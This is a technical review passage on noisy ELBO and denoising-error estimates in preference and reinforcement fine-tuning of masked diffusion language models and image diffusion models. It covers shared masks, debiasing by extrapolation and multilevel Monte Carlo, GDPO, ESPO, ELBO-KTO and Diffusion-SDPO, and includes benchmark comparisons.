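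$L_{\text{out}}$ is convenient because it needs only one draw and its gradients are unbiased. It is also an upper bound on $L_{\text{in}}$, so lowering it limits $L_{\text{in}}$, but the bound is informative only when it is close. When the variance is in the hundreds or thousands, most of $L_{\text{out}}$ is noise, and a model can lower it substantially by making its score estimates less variable, without learning anything about which output people prefer. $L_{\text{in}}$ better describes what DPO is supposed to do, but its gradient is much harder to estimate without bias.

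### More draws and coupled draws

The simplest remedy is to average more draws inside the score. With $K$ independent draws, the bias eventually shrinks like $1/K$, while computation grows in proportion to $K$. Zhu and colleagues used eight draws per ELBO, which took about eight times the computation of one. They considered this acceptable because the whole preference run still used less than 0.5% of the computation of pretraining. With a fixed amount of computation, though, using eight draws per pair means training on an eighth as many pairs. Reducing $v$ to 1 by averaging alone would take 44 draws from $v=44$ and over 2,000 from $v=2184$.

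Coupling the random draws of the trained model and its reference, so that both use the same time steps and masks, takes no extra network passes. In LLaDA 1.5, this lowered the score variance by a factor of about a thousand. Sharing draws between the preferred and rejected outputs is less dependable, because their errors may not be positively correlated. Two images of the same size can use identical noise, but two texts of different lengths can share only the time step or the fraction of masked words, not the masks themselves.

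Draws can also be shared in KTO. Jindal and colleagues subtract the batch's average score from each response's score before applying the logistic function. They suggest that sharing draws across the batch would make more of the noise cancel, but they have not tried it. Unlike subtracting a reward baseline in a policy gradient, subtracting this average changes the expected gradient, because the logistic function is nonlinear.

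Another option is to change the weight function, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *Linear-DPO*. They note that Diffusion-DPO multiplies the difference in denoising errors by a large constant, such as 2,500, which makes the gradient weight so volatile that existing methods need gradient clipping and learning rates as low as $10^{-8}$. They remove the constant from in front of the weight and replace the logistic curve with the straight line $0.5-0.2\hat s$, clipped between a small positive number and 1. They do this to keep updates from fading too early, but a straight line also has no convexity bias, since its average equals its value at the average score. Clipping brings the bias back when the noise is large, because the line covers scores only from about −2.5 to 2.5. At $v=44$, the average weight for a score of 2 is about 0.38, almost the same as with the logistic curve. The covariance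 between weight and score gradient also remains.

### Debiasing

$L_{\text{in}}$ is a nested expectation, which is an average of a nonlinear function of another average. The outer average is over preference pairs, and the inner average is over time steps and masks. Researchers in operations research and statistics have developed ways to estimate nested expectations with little or no bias.

He and Kasiviswanathan use extrapolation. Take two independent score estimates for the same pair, $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_2$. Averaging them before applying the loss halves the leading error compared with applying the loss to each, so a suitable combination cancels it:

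$$2f\Big(\frac{\hat s_1+\hat s_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{f(\hat s_1)+f(\hat s_2)}{2}.$$

If each estimate uses $m$ draws, the remaining bias shrinks like $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$. The method needs no network passes beyond those for the two estimates. He and Kasiviswanathan apply it to the derivative of the outer function, which in DPO is the gradient weight. Applying it to the loss before differentiating, as here, also corrects the covariance.

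Extrapolation works well when the noise is moderate. At a score of 2 with $v=1$ for each estimate, simple averaging gives a mean weight of 0.14, and extrapolation gives 0.12, the noise-free value. At $v=44$, extrapolation only lowers the mean weight from 0.34 to 0.30. An individual extrapolated weight can also be negative, which pushes the model the wrong way on that pair.

Multilevel Monte Carlo can remove the bias entirely. Şen, Hu and Kuhn (2026), in *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization*, give a clear account of the idea. Let $Y_j$ be the loss computed from the average of $2^j$ score estimates. As $j$ grows, $Y_j$ approaches the true loss, which can therefore be written as the mean of a sum of corrections:

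$$f(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_0 + (Y_1-Y_0) + (Y_2-Y_1) + \cdots\big].$$

The program picks one level $j$ at random, with probability $q_j$, computes only that level's correction, and divides it by $q_j$. High levels take more computation, so the program picks them rarely, and the division makes up for their rarity. Each correction compares the loss at the average of all $2^j$ estimates with the average of the losses at the two half-sample averages. Both terms use the same draws, so most of the noise cancels, which keeps the variance under control.

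For the logistic loss, these corrections eventually shrink like $2^{-j}$. If $q_j$ is proportional to $2^{-1.5j}$, both the expected number of draws and the variance are finite. About 65% of pairs then use a single draw and the average is 2.2, but roughly one pair in 180 needs 32 or more. Such uneven workloads are hard to run efficiently on hardware that processes pairs in batches. Setting a highest level caps the number of draws per pair but leaves a small bias.

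Removing the bias increases variance. *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods* (2021) describes a version whose expected computation and variance grow only logarithmically as the permitted bias shrinks. *Convergence of Multi-Level Markov Chain Monte Carlo Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2026) also finds logarithmic growth in computation, for gradients estimated with Markov chains, and warns of the added variance. In DPO the increase could be severe if the score is already very noisy, because the corrections shrink quickly only once the averaged score has a variance of around 1. Starting from $v=2184$, reaching that level takes about 11 doublings of the number of draws. It would make sense to couple the draws first and then remove the remaining bias.

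The theoretical results that He and Kasiviswanathan prove or collect give some idea of the possible savings. The table uses them to show how the number of draws needed to bring the gradient's length below $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

| Method | Draws needed, up to a constant | Increase when $\varepsilon$ halves |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging inside the loss | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 64 times |
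| Extrapolation | $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ | 23 times |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times |
| Extrapolation with variance reduction across steps | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | 11 times |

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a loss with no inner average also needs $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so with multilevel Monte Carlo the nesting adds almost nothing to the rate. But these are worst-case rates for very long runs, and they omit constants that could be decisive in practice. Preference training is often short. Zhu and colleagues went through their 350,000 pairs only once, so they also could not have saved the estimates for a pair and improved them on later visits.

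The closest precedent is *Efficient Debiased Evidence Estimation by Multilevel Monte Carlo Sampling* (2020), which applies the multilevel method to noisy gradients in variational inference, the field the ELBO comes from. He and Kasiviswanathan tested extrapolation on problems such as instrumental variable regression, and Şen and colleagues tested their estimators on option pricing and contextual bandits. For preference training, the benefit of debiasing over coupling the draws alone has been calculated but not yet tested experimentally.

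## Masked diffusion language models

In a masked diffusion language model, every likelihood in the preference score is estimated from randomly masked text. LLaDA 1.5 (Zhu et al.) measures the resulting noise in the score and tests three ways to reduce it. Later methods apply similar ideas to reinforcement learning and to responses that people rate one at a time.

### Scoring a sentence with hidden words

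If a model gives the hidden words of the response "Cats chase small mice" log-probabilities of −3, −2, −4 and −1, whichever other words it can see, the ELBO is their sum, −10. To estimate it, a program picks a time step $t$, hides each word with probability $t$, adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden words and divides by $t$. At $t=\tfrac12$, hiding "Cats" and "small" gives $-7/\tfrac12=-14$, while hiding "chase" and "mice" gives −6. At this $t$, the program has a 1 in 16 chance of hiding nothing, which gives an estimate of 0, and the same chance of hiding all four words, which gives −20.

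Zhu and colleagues avoid these extremes by choosing the number of hidden words directly. They pick $h$ uniformly between 1 and the length $L$, hide exactly $h$ words, and compute

$$\hat{\mathcal B}_\pi(y) = \frac{L}{h}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p_\pi\big(y^i\mid x,\ \text{visible words}\big).$$

This has the same mean and usually a lower variance. $h/L$ serves as the time step. The noise is worse in real text than in the example because the log-probability of "mice" depends on whether "Cats chase" is masked.

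The preference score combines four such estimates, for the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ under the trained model and the reference model:

$$\hat s_\theta = \beta\big[\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_w)-\hat{\mathcal B}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_l)-\hat{\mathcal B}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big].$$

The program draws masks for the two responses independently, so the variance of the score is a sum over the responses:

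$$\operatorname{Var}\hat s_\theta = \beta^2\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\Big[\operatorname{Var}\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y)+\operatorname{Var}\hat{\mathcal B}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-2\operatorname{Cov}\big(\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y),\hat{\mathcal B}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)\Big].$$

The variance of the preference score can be reduced in two ways, by lowering the variance of each ELBO estimate or by raising the covariance between the two models' estimates for the same response. Either one also reduces the bias that comes from passing a noisy score through the logistic loss.

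### Three measures

The simplest measure is to average more draws per ELBO, which takes proportionally more computation.

The next measure concerns how to spend a fixed number of draws. A program could draw $n_t$ time steps and, at each one, hide $n_m$ different random sets of words. The variance of the ELBO estimate is then

$$\frac{T}{n_t}+\frac{M}{n_t\,n_m},$$

where $T$ is the variance due to the choice of time step and $M$ is the average variance due to the choice of words at a given time step. Only the product $n_t n_m$ affects the cost. A second mask at the same time step reduces the second term but not the first, so the best choice is a single mask per time step.

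The third measure, common random numbers, uses the same time steps and masks for the trained model and the reference model on each response. Like spreading the draws over time steps, it adds no network passes.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effects on 128 preference pairs, repeating each calculation eight times. For the gradient they recorded only one layer of the network, because storing the full gradient for every repetition would have taken too much memory. With shared masks and four draws per ELBO, they found:

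| Time steps × masks per time step | Variance of the score | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 × 2 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 × 4 | 7.3 | 4.7 |

The formula also holds for the difference between two models that share masks, so we can use it to estimate $T$ and $M$ from the first and last rows. For the score, $T$ is about 6.8 and $M$ about 2.0, so the time step causes most of the noise. For the gradient, $T$ is about 2.9 and $M$ about 7.1, so the choice of words to mask seems to matter more. This rough calculation suggests that a method designed to stabilize the estimated likelihood may do less for the gradient that training follows.

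The variance measurements are also rough. Averaging four independent draws should divide the variance by 4, but the measured score variance fell from 44.0 with one draw to 2.2 with four, a factor of 20. A few extreme draws may have dominated the estimates. When $h$ is small, $L/h$ is large, so a single surprising word can shift the estimate substantially.

### What shared masks do to the score and the gradient

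Without shared masks, the variance of the score at four draws was 2183.7 instead of 2.2. With $\beta=0.2$ and four equally noisy ELBO estimates, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 117 for each estimated log-likelihood. The noise in each ELBO is far larger than the differences the model is meant to learn from preference training.

If the two models' estimates have the same variance $V$ and correlation $\rho$, each response contributes $2\beta^2V(1-\rho)$ to the variance of the score. With separate masks $\rho$ is zero, so

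$$1-\rho = \frac{2.2}{2183.7}\approx 0.001, \qquad \rho\approx 0.999.$$

Zhu and colleagues also measured the correlation between the two models' estimates, which fell from 0.999985 after 20 training steps to 0.999152 at the end. However, they apparently computed it across 128 different examples rather than across repeated masks of the same example. Long responses have much lower likelihoods than short ones under both models, which pushes such a correlation towards 1 even without shared noise. Even so, the gap between the correlation and 1 grew more than fiftyfold during training, as one would expect if sharing cancels less noise as the models move apart.

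A thousandfold change in the variance of the score changed the variance of the gradient only about fourfold, from 2.5 to 10.6. The reason is that the reference model is frozen, so its ELBO has no gradient. The score gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\hat s_\theta=\beta\big[\nabla_\theta\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_l)\big],$$

and its variance is the same whichever masks the reference model sees. Sharing masks affects the gradient of the loss only through the weight $\sigma(-\hat s_\theta)$. That weight stays near one half early in training if the models share masks. If they don't, the score has a standard deviation of about 47, and the weight is close to 0 or 1 almost at random.

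Suppose the score gradient has mean $g$ and variance $V_g$, and is independent of the weight. A constant weight of one half gives a variance of $V_g/4$. A weight that is 0 or 1 with equal probability gives $V_g/2+\|g\|^2/4$, which doubles the variance from the masks and adds a term because training skips pairs at random. The weight stays between 0 and 1 however noisy the score is, which limits how much that noise can increase the gradient variance.

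### Training LLaDA 1.5

Zhu and colleagues started with LLaDA 8B Instruct, which had been pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and then trained on 4.5 million supervised examples. They trained it for one pass over 350,000 internally collected preference pairs, of which about 35% were creative writing, 14% mathematics and 5% programming. They used reward models to help select the pairs and replaced some of the preferred responses with outputs from stronger language models. They also added a supervised term to the loss, with a weight of 0.05, to keep training stable. With eight draws per ELBO, the run took about 405 H100 GPU-hours.

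The main comparison is between LLaDA 1.5, which used eight draws per ELBO and shared masks, and naive DPO, which used one draw and separate masks. LLaDA 1.5 scored higher on all nine benchmarks but used about eight times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using random draws better and how much came from using more of them.

The ablation runs help fill the gap. The next table combines them with the main comparison, for runs with one mask per time step. It gives scores out of 100 on seven benchmarks: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, GPQA for science, HumanEval and MBPP for programming, IFEval for following precise instructions, and Arena-Hard for open-ended requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

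| | Starting model | 1 draw, separate (naive DPO) | 1 draw, shared | 4 draws, separate | 4 draws, shared | 8 draws, shared (LLaDA 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| MATH | 42.2 | 41.6 | 41.7 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 47.0 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
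| IFEval | 62.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Average of the seven | 45.2 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.4 |

Sharing masks raised the average by 0.7 points with one draw and by 0.8 points with four, without extra computation. Using four draws instead of one raised it by about 1.5 points whether or not the models shared masks. LLaDA 1.5 scored 2.6 points higher than naive DPO, and about three quarters of that lead came with the extra draws. The paper does not report how naive DPO performs if it uses eight times the computation in some other way, such as training on more pairs.

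Spreading draws over time steps also helped. With four draws and shared masks, the average was 47.9 for four time steps with one mask each, 47.2 for two time steps with two masks each, and 46.5 for one time step with four masks. The last is hardly better than a single draw, though it takes four times the compute.

### Mixed benchmarks and missing repeats

The effect of sharing masks varies by benchmark. With four draws, using separate masks instead of shared ones lowered the HumanEval score from 51.2 to 47.0, barely changed MATH (42.3 to 42.4), and raised Arena-Hard from 13.9 to 15.6.

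Zhu and colleagues explain that benchmark scores depend on both optimization and generalization, and that their method is designed to improve only optimization. They suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data patterns. This is doubtful as stated, because the trained model sees the same number of randomly masked texts either way. Separate masks add variety only to what the frozen reference model sees. They also make the weights on the pairs more random and flatter on average, which changes what training optimizes and might improve some benchmark scores.

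The rise in Arena-Hard may also be due to chance. With one draw per ELBO, sharing masks had the opposite effect, raising the score from 11.9 to 13.5. The HumanEval result is more consistent, since sharing masks helped with both one draw and four.

Zhu and colleagues trained the full method with three seeds but report no repeat runs for naive DPO or any ablation setting. The standard deviations across the three runs were 0.6 points on GSM8K, 0.3 on MATH, 1.0 on GPQA, 0.7 on HumanEval, 0.8 on MBPP and 0.9 on IFEval. They left out benchmarks judged by a language model, including Arena-Hard. If the other settings vary as much from run to run, the difference between two single HumanEval runs has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a 4.2-point drop is probably real. Most of the other differences at four draws are too small to interpret. The noisier settings may vary more between seeds, in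 which case this calculation underestimates the variation.

The decoding method also affects the results. Zhu and colleagues report each model's best result across several decoding methods. When they used only low-confidence remasking, which hides the words the model is least sure of and predicts them again, LLaDA 1.5 scored lower than its starting model on HumanEval (47.0 against 49.4) and IFEval (60.1 against 62.2).

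In a smaller test on 10,000 public mathematics pairs, naive DPO lowered the GSM8K score from 78.6 to 77.1, while the full method raised it to 78.8. This suggests that the internal dataset doesn't explain the advantage over naive DPO, though the full method improved on the starting model by only 0.2 points.

### Complementary masks

Reinforcement learning needs the same likelihoods as DPO. Its updates multiply each advantage by the ratio of the response's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. An early method, diffu-GRPO, masks the entire response and predicts every token from the prompt alone. This takes one network pass but ignores how the tokens depend on each other.

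Coupled-GRPO, which Gong and colleagues introduced with a programming model called DiffuCoder, uses two masked copies of each response. The copies have time steps $t$ and $1-t$, and each word is hidden in exactly one of them:

| | Cats | chase | small | mice | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, $t=\tfrac12$ | hidden | visible | hidden | visible | −14 |
| Second copy, $t=\tfrac12$ | visible | hidden | visible | hidden | −6 |

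The average is −10, the correct ELBO in the earlier example. When one copy hides the difficult words, the other hides the easy ones, so their errors have opposite signs. The errors cancel less completely when the copies hide different numbers of words. Hiding only "small" at $t=\tfrac14$ gives −16, and hiding the other three words at $t=\tfrac34$ gives −8, so the average is −12. In real text, the log-probabilities also change with the visible words, and no pairing of masks removes this variation.

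Complementary masks ensure that every word contributes to every update. With two independent masks at $t=\tfrac12$, a quarter of the words would be visible in both copies and so contribute nothing. If the choice of which words to mask causes most of the gradient noise, as the LLaDA 1.5 measurements suggest, it is sensible to use a second network pass for the complementary mask.

Coupled-GRPO treats each word's log-probability as the likelihood of that word and computes a separate ratio for each, instead of adding the log-probabilities up into one ELBO. The ELBO is a valid lower bound only for the whole response, so a single word's share of it has no exact meaning as a probability.

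### Fixed time steps

Group diffusion policy optimization (GDPO), from *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, deals with the other source of noise by using fixed time steps. It chooses them by Gaussian quadrature, a standard technique that estimates the area under a curve (here, the loss over time) from a weighted average of its values at a few carefully chosen points. For two points between 0 and 1, the rule is

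$$\int_0^1 f(t)\,dt \approx \tfrac12 f(0.211)+\tfrac12 f(0.789).$$

The two-point rule with unrounded points $\tfrac12\pm\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}$ is exact for any polynomial up to degree three. For $f(t)=t^2$ it always gives $\tfrac13$, whereas an estimate from a single random time step has a variance of 0.089. The three-point rule uses time steps of about 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, with weights of $\tfrac{5}{18}$, $\tfrac49$ and $\tfrac{5}{18}$, and is exact up to degree five.

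GDPO hides one random set of words at each quadrature point, so some noise remains. The estimator was tested on 1,000 texts, and 16 estimates per text were compared with an average over 1,024 random draws. Quadrature had lower error and variance than random time steps for the same number of network passes, and two or three points gave most of the benefit.

They then trained four models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and varied only the ELBO estimator. Three-point quadrature clearly outperformed random time steps, even when random time steps used more network passes. This is better evidence than a comparison between complete methods, because the objective and hyperparameters stayed the same. But the experiment does not separate the effect of lower variance from that of the small bias introduced by fixed time steps, which also change the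 masking levels the model trains on.

Using more quadrature points slows training only modestly, because most of the time goes into generating responses, which doesn't depend on the number of points. In six hours, diffu-GRPO completed 4,500 iterations with one network pass per likelihood, while GDPO completed 3,800 with two passes and 3,500 with three.

### Combining the couplings

ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimization (ESPO), from Ou and colleagues, uses both shared and complementary masks. It treats the whole response as one action and computes a single ratio,

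$$\rho = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y)-\hat{\mathcal B}_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}{L}\Big),$$

where "old" refers to the model that wrote the response. Both models see the same masks, and for each mask the program also evaluates the complementary one and averages the two results. Dividing by the length $L$ keeps the exponential from exploding on long responses.

Shared masks are especially useful in this ratio. On the first update after generating responses, the current and old models are identical, so shared masks give a ratio of exactly 1. Separate masks would make the ratio random before the model had changed, and some responses could trigger clipping, which is meant to limit real changes in the model.

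ESPO also includes a KL penalty equal to half the squared difference between the current and reference models' ELBOs. If the estimated difference has variance $v$, squaring it adds $v/2$ to the average penalty, so noise makes the current model appear farther from the reference model. Sharing masks keeps this error small. Ou and colleagues also tried the alternatives $k_1$ and $k_3$, but training on Sudoku collapsed with $k_1$ in the loss and stalled with $k_3$.

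The next table shows accuracy in percent for LLaDA 8B with responses of up to 256 tokens. The two groups of rows come from different papers.

| Experiments | Method | GSM8K | Countdown | 4×4 Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | Starting model | 76.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| GDPO | diffu-GRPO | 79.8 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| GDPO | Coupled-GRPO | not tested | 43.8 | 21.0 |
| GDPO | GDPO | not tested | 67.2 | 24.2 |
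| GDPO | GDPO after extra supervised training | 82.8 | 74.2 | 26.4 |
| ESPO | Starting model | 76.2 | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| ESPO | diffu-GRPO | 78.1 | 31.3 | 24.1 |
| ESPO | ESPO | 82.3 | 82.0 | 84.7 |

GDPO beat coupled-GRPO on both puzzles, by 23 points on Countdown and 3 on Sudoku. This doesn't show that quadrature is better than complementary masks, because coupled-GRPO computes a ratio for each word and GDPO computes one for the whole response. The large gap between ESPO and GDPO on Sudoku is also hard to interpret, because ESPO's prompt included a solved example and GDPO's did not. This difference probably explains why even the starting models scored differently.

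Ou and colleagues' ablations suggest that the unit of action is a major cause of ESPO's success. On Sudoku, training was unstable and eventually collapsed when the ELBO was applied word by word. When it was applied to the whole response, the model learned quickly and reached the highest reward. They did not train a version without shared masks or one without complementary masks, so how much each coupling contributed to the final scores is unknown.

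Sudoku training was noticeably faster with two or four draws than with one, but Countdown benefited much less. In a test on programming tasks, going from one draw to four raised the training time for 100 steps by 61%, from 5.6 to 9.1 hours. The same increase would roughly quadruple the training time in DPO, which generates no responses during training and so uses nearly all its computation on likelihoods. Variance reduction that adds no network passes is therefore more useful in DPO than in reinforcement learning.

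ESPO and LLaDA 1.5 performed similarly on HumanEval, with averages of 40.1% and 40.3% over three response lengths. ESPO did better on MBPP, with 45.4% against 39.4%. But ESPO was trained specifically on programming problems with automatic tests, while LLaDA 1.5 was trained on general preferences.

### Learning from unpaired judgements

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a single response instead of a comparison between two. ELBO-KTO, the method from Jindal and colleagues, trains a masked diffusion model on such judgements. For each response $i$, it estimates the margin

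$$\hat r_i = \hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_i)-\hat{\mathcal B}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i),$$

subtracts the average margin $\bar r$ of the batch, and applies the loss

$$\lambda_i\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,z_i(\hat r_i-\bar r)\big)\big],$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one. The weight $\lambda_i$ can differ between good and bad responses, which helps when the data contain many more of one kind. Training raises the margins of good responses and lowers those of bad ones.

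The theory tracks the noise in the centered margins. If each margin has variance $v$, any two margins in a batch of $m$ have covariance $c$, and this is the same for every pair, the variance of a centered margin is

$$\Psi=\frac{m-1}{m}(v-c).$$

Jindal and colleagues prove that the bias of the batch loss is at most $\lambda_{\max}\frac{\beta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\Psi}$ and its variance at most $\big(\lambda_{\max}\frac{\beta}{4}\big)^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\Psi$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the larger of the two response weights. Both bounds fall when the trained and reference models share masks, because this lowers $v$. The bound on the gradient variance also includes the noise in $\nabla_\theta\hat r_i$, which sharing masks with a frozen model cannot reduce.

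At $\beta=0.2$, the score variances of 2.2 and 2183.7 measured in LLaDA 1.5 correspond to margin variances of about 27 and 27,000. For a batch of eight with $\lambda_{\max}=1$ and independent margins, the bound on the loss bias is then about 0.25 with shared masks and 7.7 with separate ones. The second bound is uninformative because the loss lies between 0 and 1.

Noise affects KTO differently from DPO. When the score is extremely noisy, the DPO weight stays near one half on average. The KTO gradient weight is proportional to $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is $\beta$ times the centered margin, so it peaks at $u=0$ and falls toward zero on both sides. If the noise is Gaussian with the larger margin variance above, the average weight for a response whose noise-free $u$ is 0 falls to about a twentieth of its noise-free value. Training with separate masks would therefore almost stop for most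 responses, with occasional large updates when noise put $u$ near zero.

Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B on two public datasets, using eight draws per ELBO for kto-mix-14k and four for UltraFeedback-Binary. To save memory, they computed the reference model's ELBOs before training. To share masks between the reference model and the model being trained, a program that does this has to store the masks or recreate them from a seed tied to each response.

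GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with those of the starting model. The table shows win rates in percent, with ties split equally.

| Responses | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| The dataset's good responses | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| The dataset's bad responses | 47.3 | 40.0 |

A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave ELBO-KTO similar win rates of 63.8% and 62.2%. As Jindal and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with LLaDA 1.5 is uneven because ELBO-KTO trained on data from the same sources as the test prompts, while LLaDA 1.5 trained on a different and much larger collection. On other tasks, the UltraFeedback model improved from 79.5% to 82.8% on GSM8K, stayed level on HumanEval, and fell from 78.0% to 77.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

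Subtracting the batch average raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points across three combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate. Jindal and colleagues describe it as a control variate and prove that no other single baseline for the whole batch gives the centered margins a lower variance. But it also changes the expected gradient. Without centering, a general drift in the margins could push many responses into the flat parts of the logistic curve, where they have little influence even if the margins contain no noise. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from lower variance. The reported results also don't include a run with separate masks, so the evidence for shared masks in ELBO-KTO remains theoretical.

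## Diffusion models for images and video

Image and video diffusion models corrupt their training examples with Gaussian noise instead of masks. Fine-tuning still requires estimating likelihoods from random draws, but two images of the same size can use all the same draws.

### Four denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO, the standard method for training on stored pairs of images, scores each image by how well a model can remove noise from it. For an image $y$ made for prompt $x$, the program picks a time step $t$ and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and makes a noisy copy, $y_t = a_t y + b_t\varepsilon$. The network predicts the noise from this copy, with the denoising error

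$$\ell_\theta(y,\varepsilon) = \big\|\varepsilon_\theta(y_t,t,x)-\varepsilon\big\|^2.$$

A low error suggests that the model finds the image likely. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the loss as a comparison of four such errors:

$$\Delta = \big[\ell_\theta(y_w,\varepsilon_w)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w,\varepsilon_w)\big]-\big[\ell_\theta(y_l,\varepsilon_l)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l,\varepsilon_l)\big], \qquad L = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta T\omega_t\,\Delta\big).$$

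$T$ is the number of time steps, and $\omega_t$ is a weight that depends on the time step. $\Delta$ is negative when the trained model has improved on the reference model more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. With a multiplier $\beta T\omega_t$ of 2,500, a random error of 0.001 in $\Delta$ shifts the preference score by 2.5, which can move a pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.08.

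All four errors use the same time step. The trained and reference models also receive the same noisy copy of each image, so $\Delta$ is exactly zero at the start of training.

Papers differ on whether $\varepsilon_w$ and $\varepsilon_l$ should be the same. Lai and colleagues use the same noise for both images to reduce variance. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single draw in its training algorithm. Lei and colleagues draw separate noise for each image, as do Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*.

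### One noise draw or two

An image with a single pixel shows what is at stake. Suppose pixel values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noisy copy is $(y+\varepsilon)/\sqrt2$. The best prediction of the noise is then $(y+\varepsilon)/2$, which is off by $(y-\varepsilon)/2$. Let the reference model make this prediction, and suppose training has added a small constant $\delta$ to it. Then

$$\Delta = \delta(y_w-y_l)-\delta(\varepsilon_w-\varepsilon_l).$$

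The second term vanishes when the noise is shared, but with separate noise it has variance $2\delta^2$, which is as large as the mean square of the first term for two unrelated images.

But if training has instead raised the prediction by $\delta$ for the preferred image and lowered it by $\delta$ for the rejected one, the noise term becomes $-\delta(\varepsilon_w+\varepsilon_l)$. Sharing the noise between the images then doubles the term's variance from $2\delta^2$ to $4\delta^2$. A real network responds to noise differently in different images, so it could behave either way, or both ways at different time steps.

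Lai and colleagues introduce shared noise in a simplified loss, a weighted average of $\Delta$ without the logistic function. Sharing noise cannot change the expected gradient of this loss, so any variance it removes is avoidable. In the full loss, sharing noise also changes the objective, because image models usually average outside the logistic function.

Neither Lai and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report how much difference the shared noise draw makes. The thousandfold reduction measured for LLaDA 1.5 came from sharing masks between the trained model and the reference model, so it doesn't show the effect of sharing noise between two images. Measuring that effect directly would take little compute and no further training. One could take a partly trained model and a few hundred pairs, compute $\Delta$ repeatedly with shared and with separate noise, and compare the variances. The variance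 of the gradient should be compared too, because at the first training step $\Delta$ is zero either way and the choice affects only its gradient.

### When the objective is at fault

Even with an exact gradient, Diffusion-DPO can make the model worse at denoising both the preferred and the rejected image, because its loss depends only on the difference between their errors. Suppose that slightly increasing some parameter raises the denoising error by 1 unit for the preferred image and 2 units for the rejected one. Diffusion-DPO will increase that parameter, because the gap between the errors widens by 1 unit, which lowers the loss.

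Fu and colleagues observed this in Stable Diffusion 1.5. As training went on, the margin between the images grew as intended, but both denoising errors tended to rise and the generated images developed oversaturated colours and texture artifacts. Each update averaged over 2,048 pairs, so noise in the individual draws is an unlikely cause.

Their remedy is to shrink the part of the gradient that comes from the rejected image. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two errors, a small step along $-(g_w-\lambda g_l)$ changes the preferred image's error in proportion to

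$$-\big(\|g_w\|^2-\lambda\,g_w^\top g_l\big).$$

To first order, the loss on the preferred image therefore does not increase if $\lambda\le\|g_w\|^2/(g_w^\top g_l)$. When the inner product is zero or negative, the gradients do not conflict and $\lambda$ stays at 1. Otherwise, Diffusion-SDPO multiplies the limit by a safety factor $1-\mu$ and caps the result at 1. Computing the full gradients separately would raise the time per training step from 183 to 314 seconds, so Diffusion-SDPO uses gradients with respect to the network's output, which takes 184 seconds. This is an approximation, and the guarantee also weakens when the loss curves sharply.

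On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguarded version beat ordinary Diffusion-DPO in 68% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scorers. Much of the benefit came from simply giving the rejected image less weight. Diffusion-DPO scored 0.2743 on HPS v2, a preference score, compared with 0.2803 for a constant $\lambda$ and 0.2827 for the adaptive $\lambda$. Gains were smaller on the larger SDXL model.

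The choice of noise affects the safeguard as well as the variance. In the single-pixel model, extended to many independent pixels, shared noise gives the two output gradients a common part, and the limit on $\lambda$ is about $2(1-\mu)$, or 0.2 at the setting Fu and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.5. With separate noise and unrelated images, the inner product would be close to zero and $\lambda$ would nearly always be 1. If real networks behave similarly, switching to separate noise would largely disable the safeguard.

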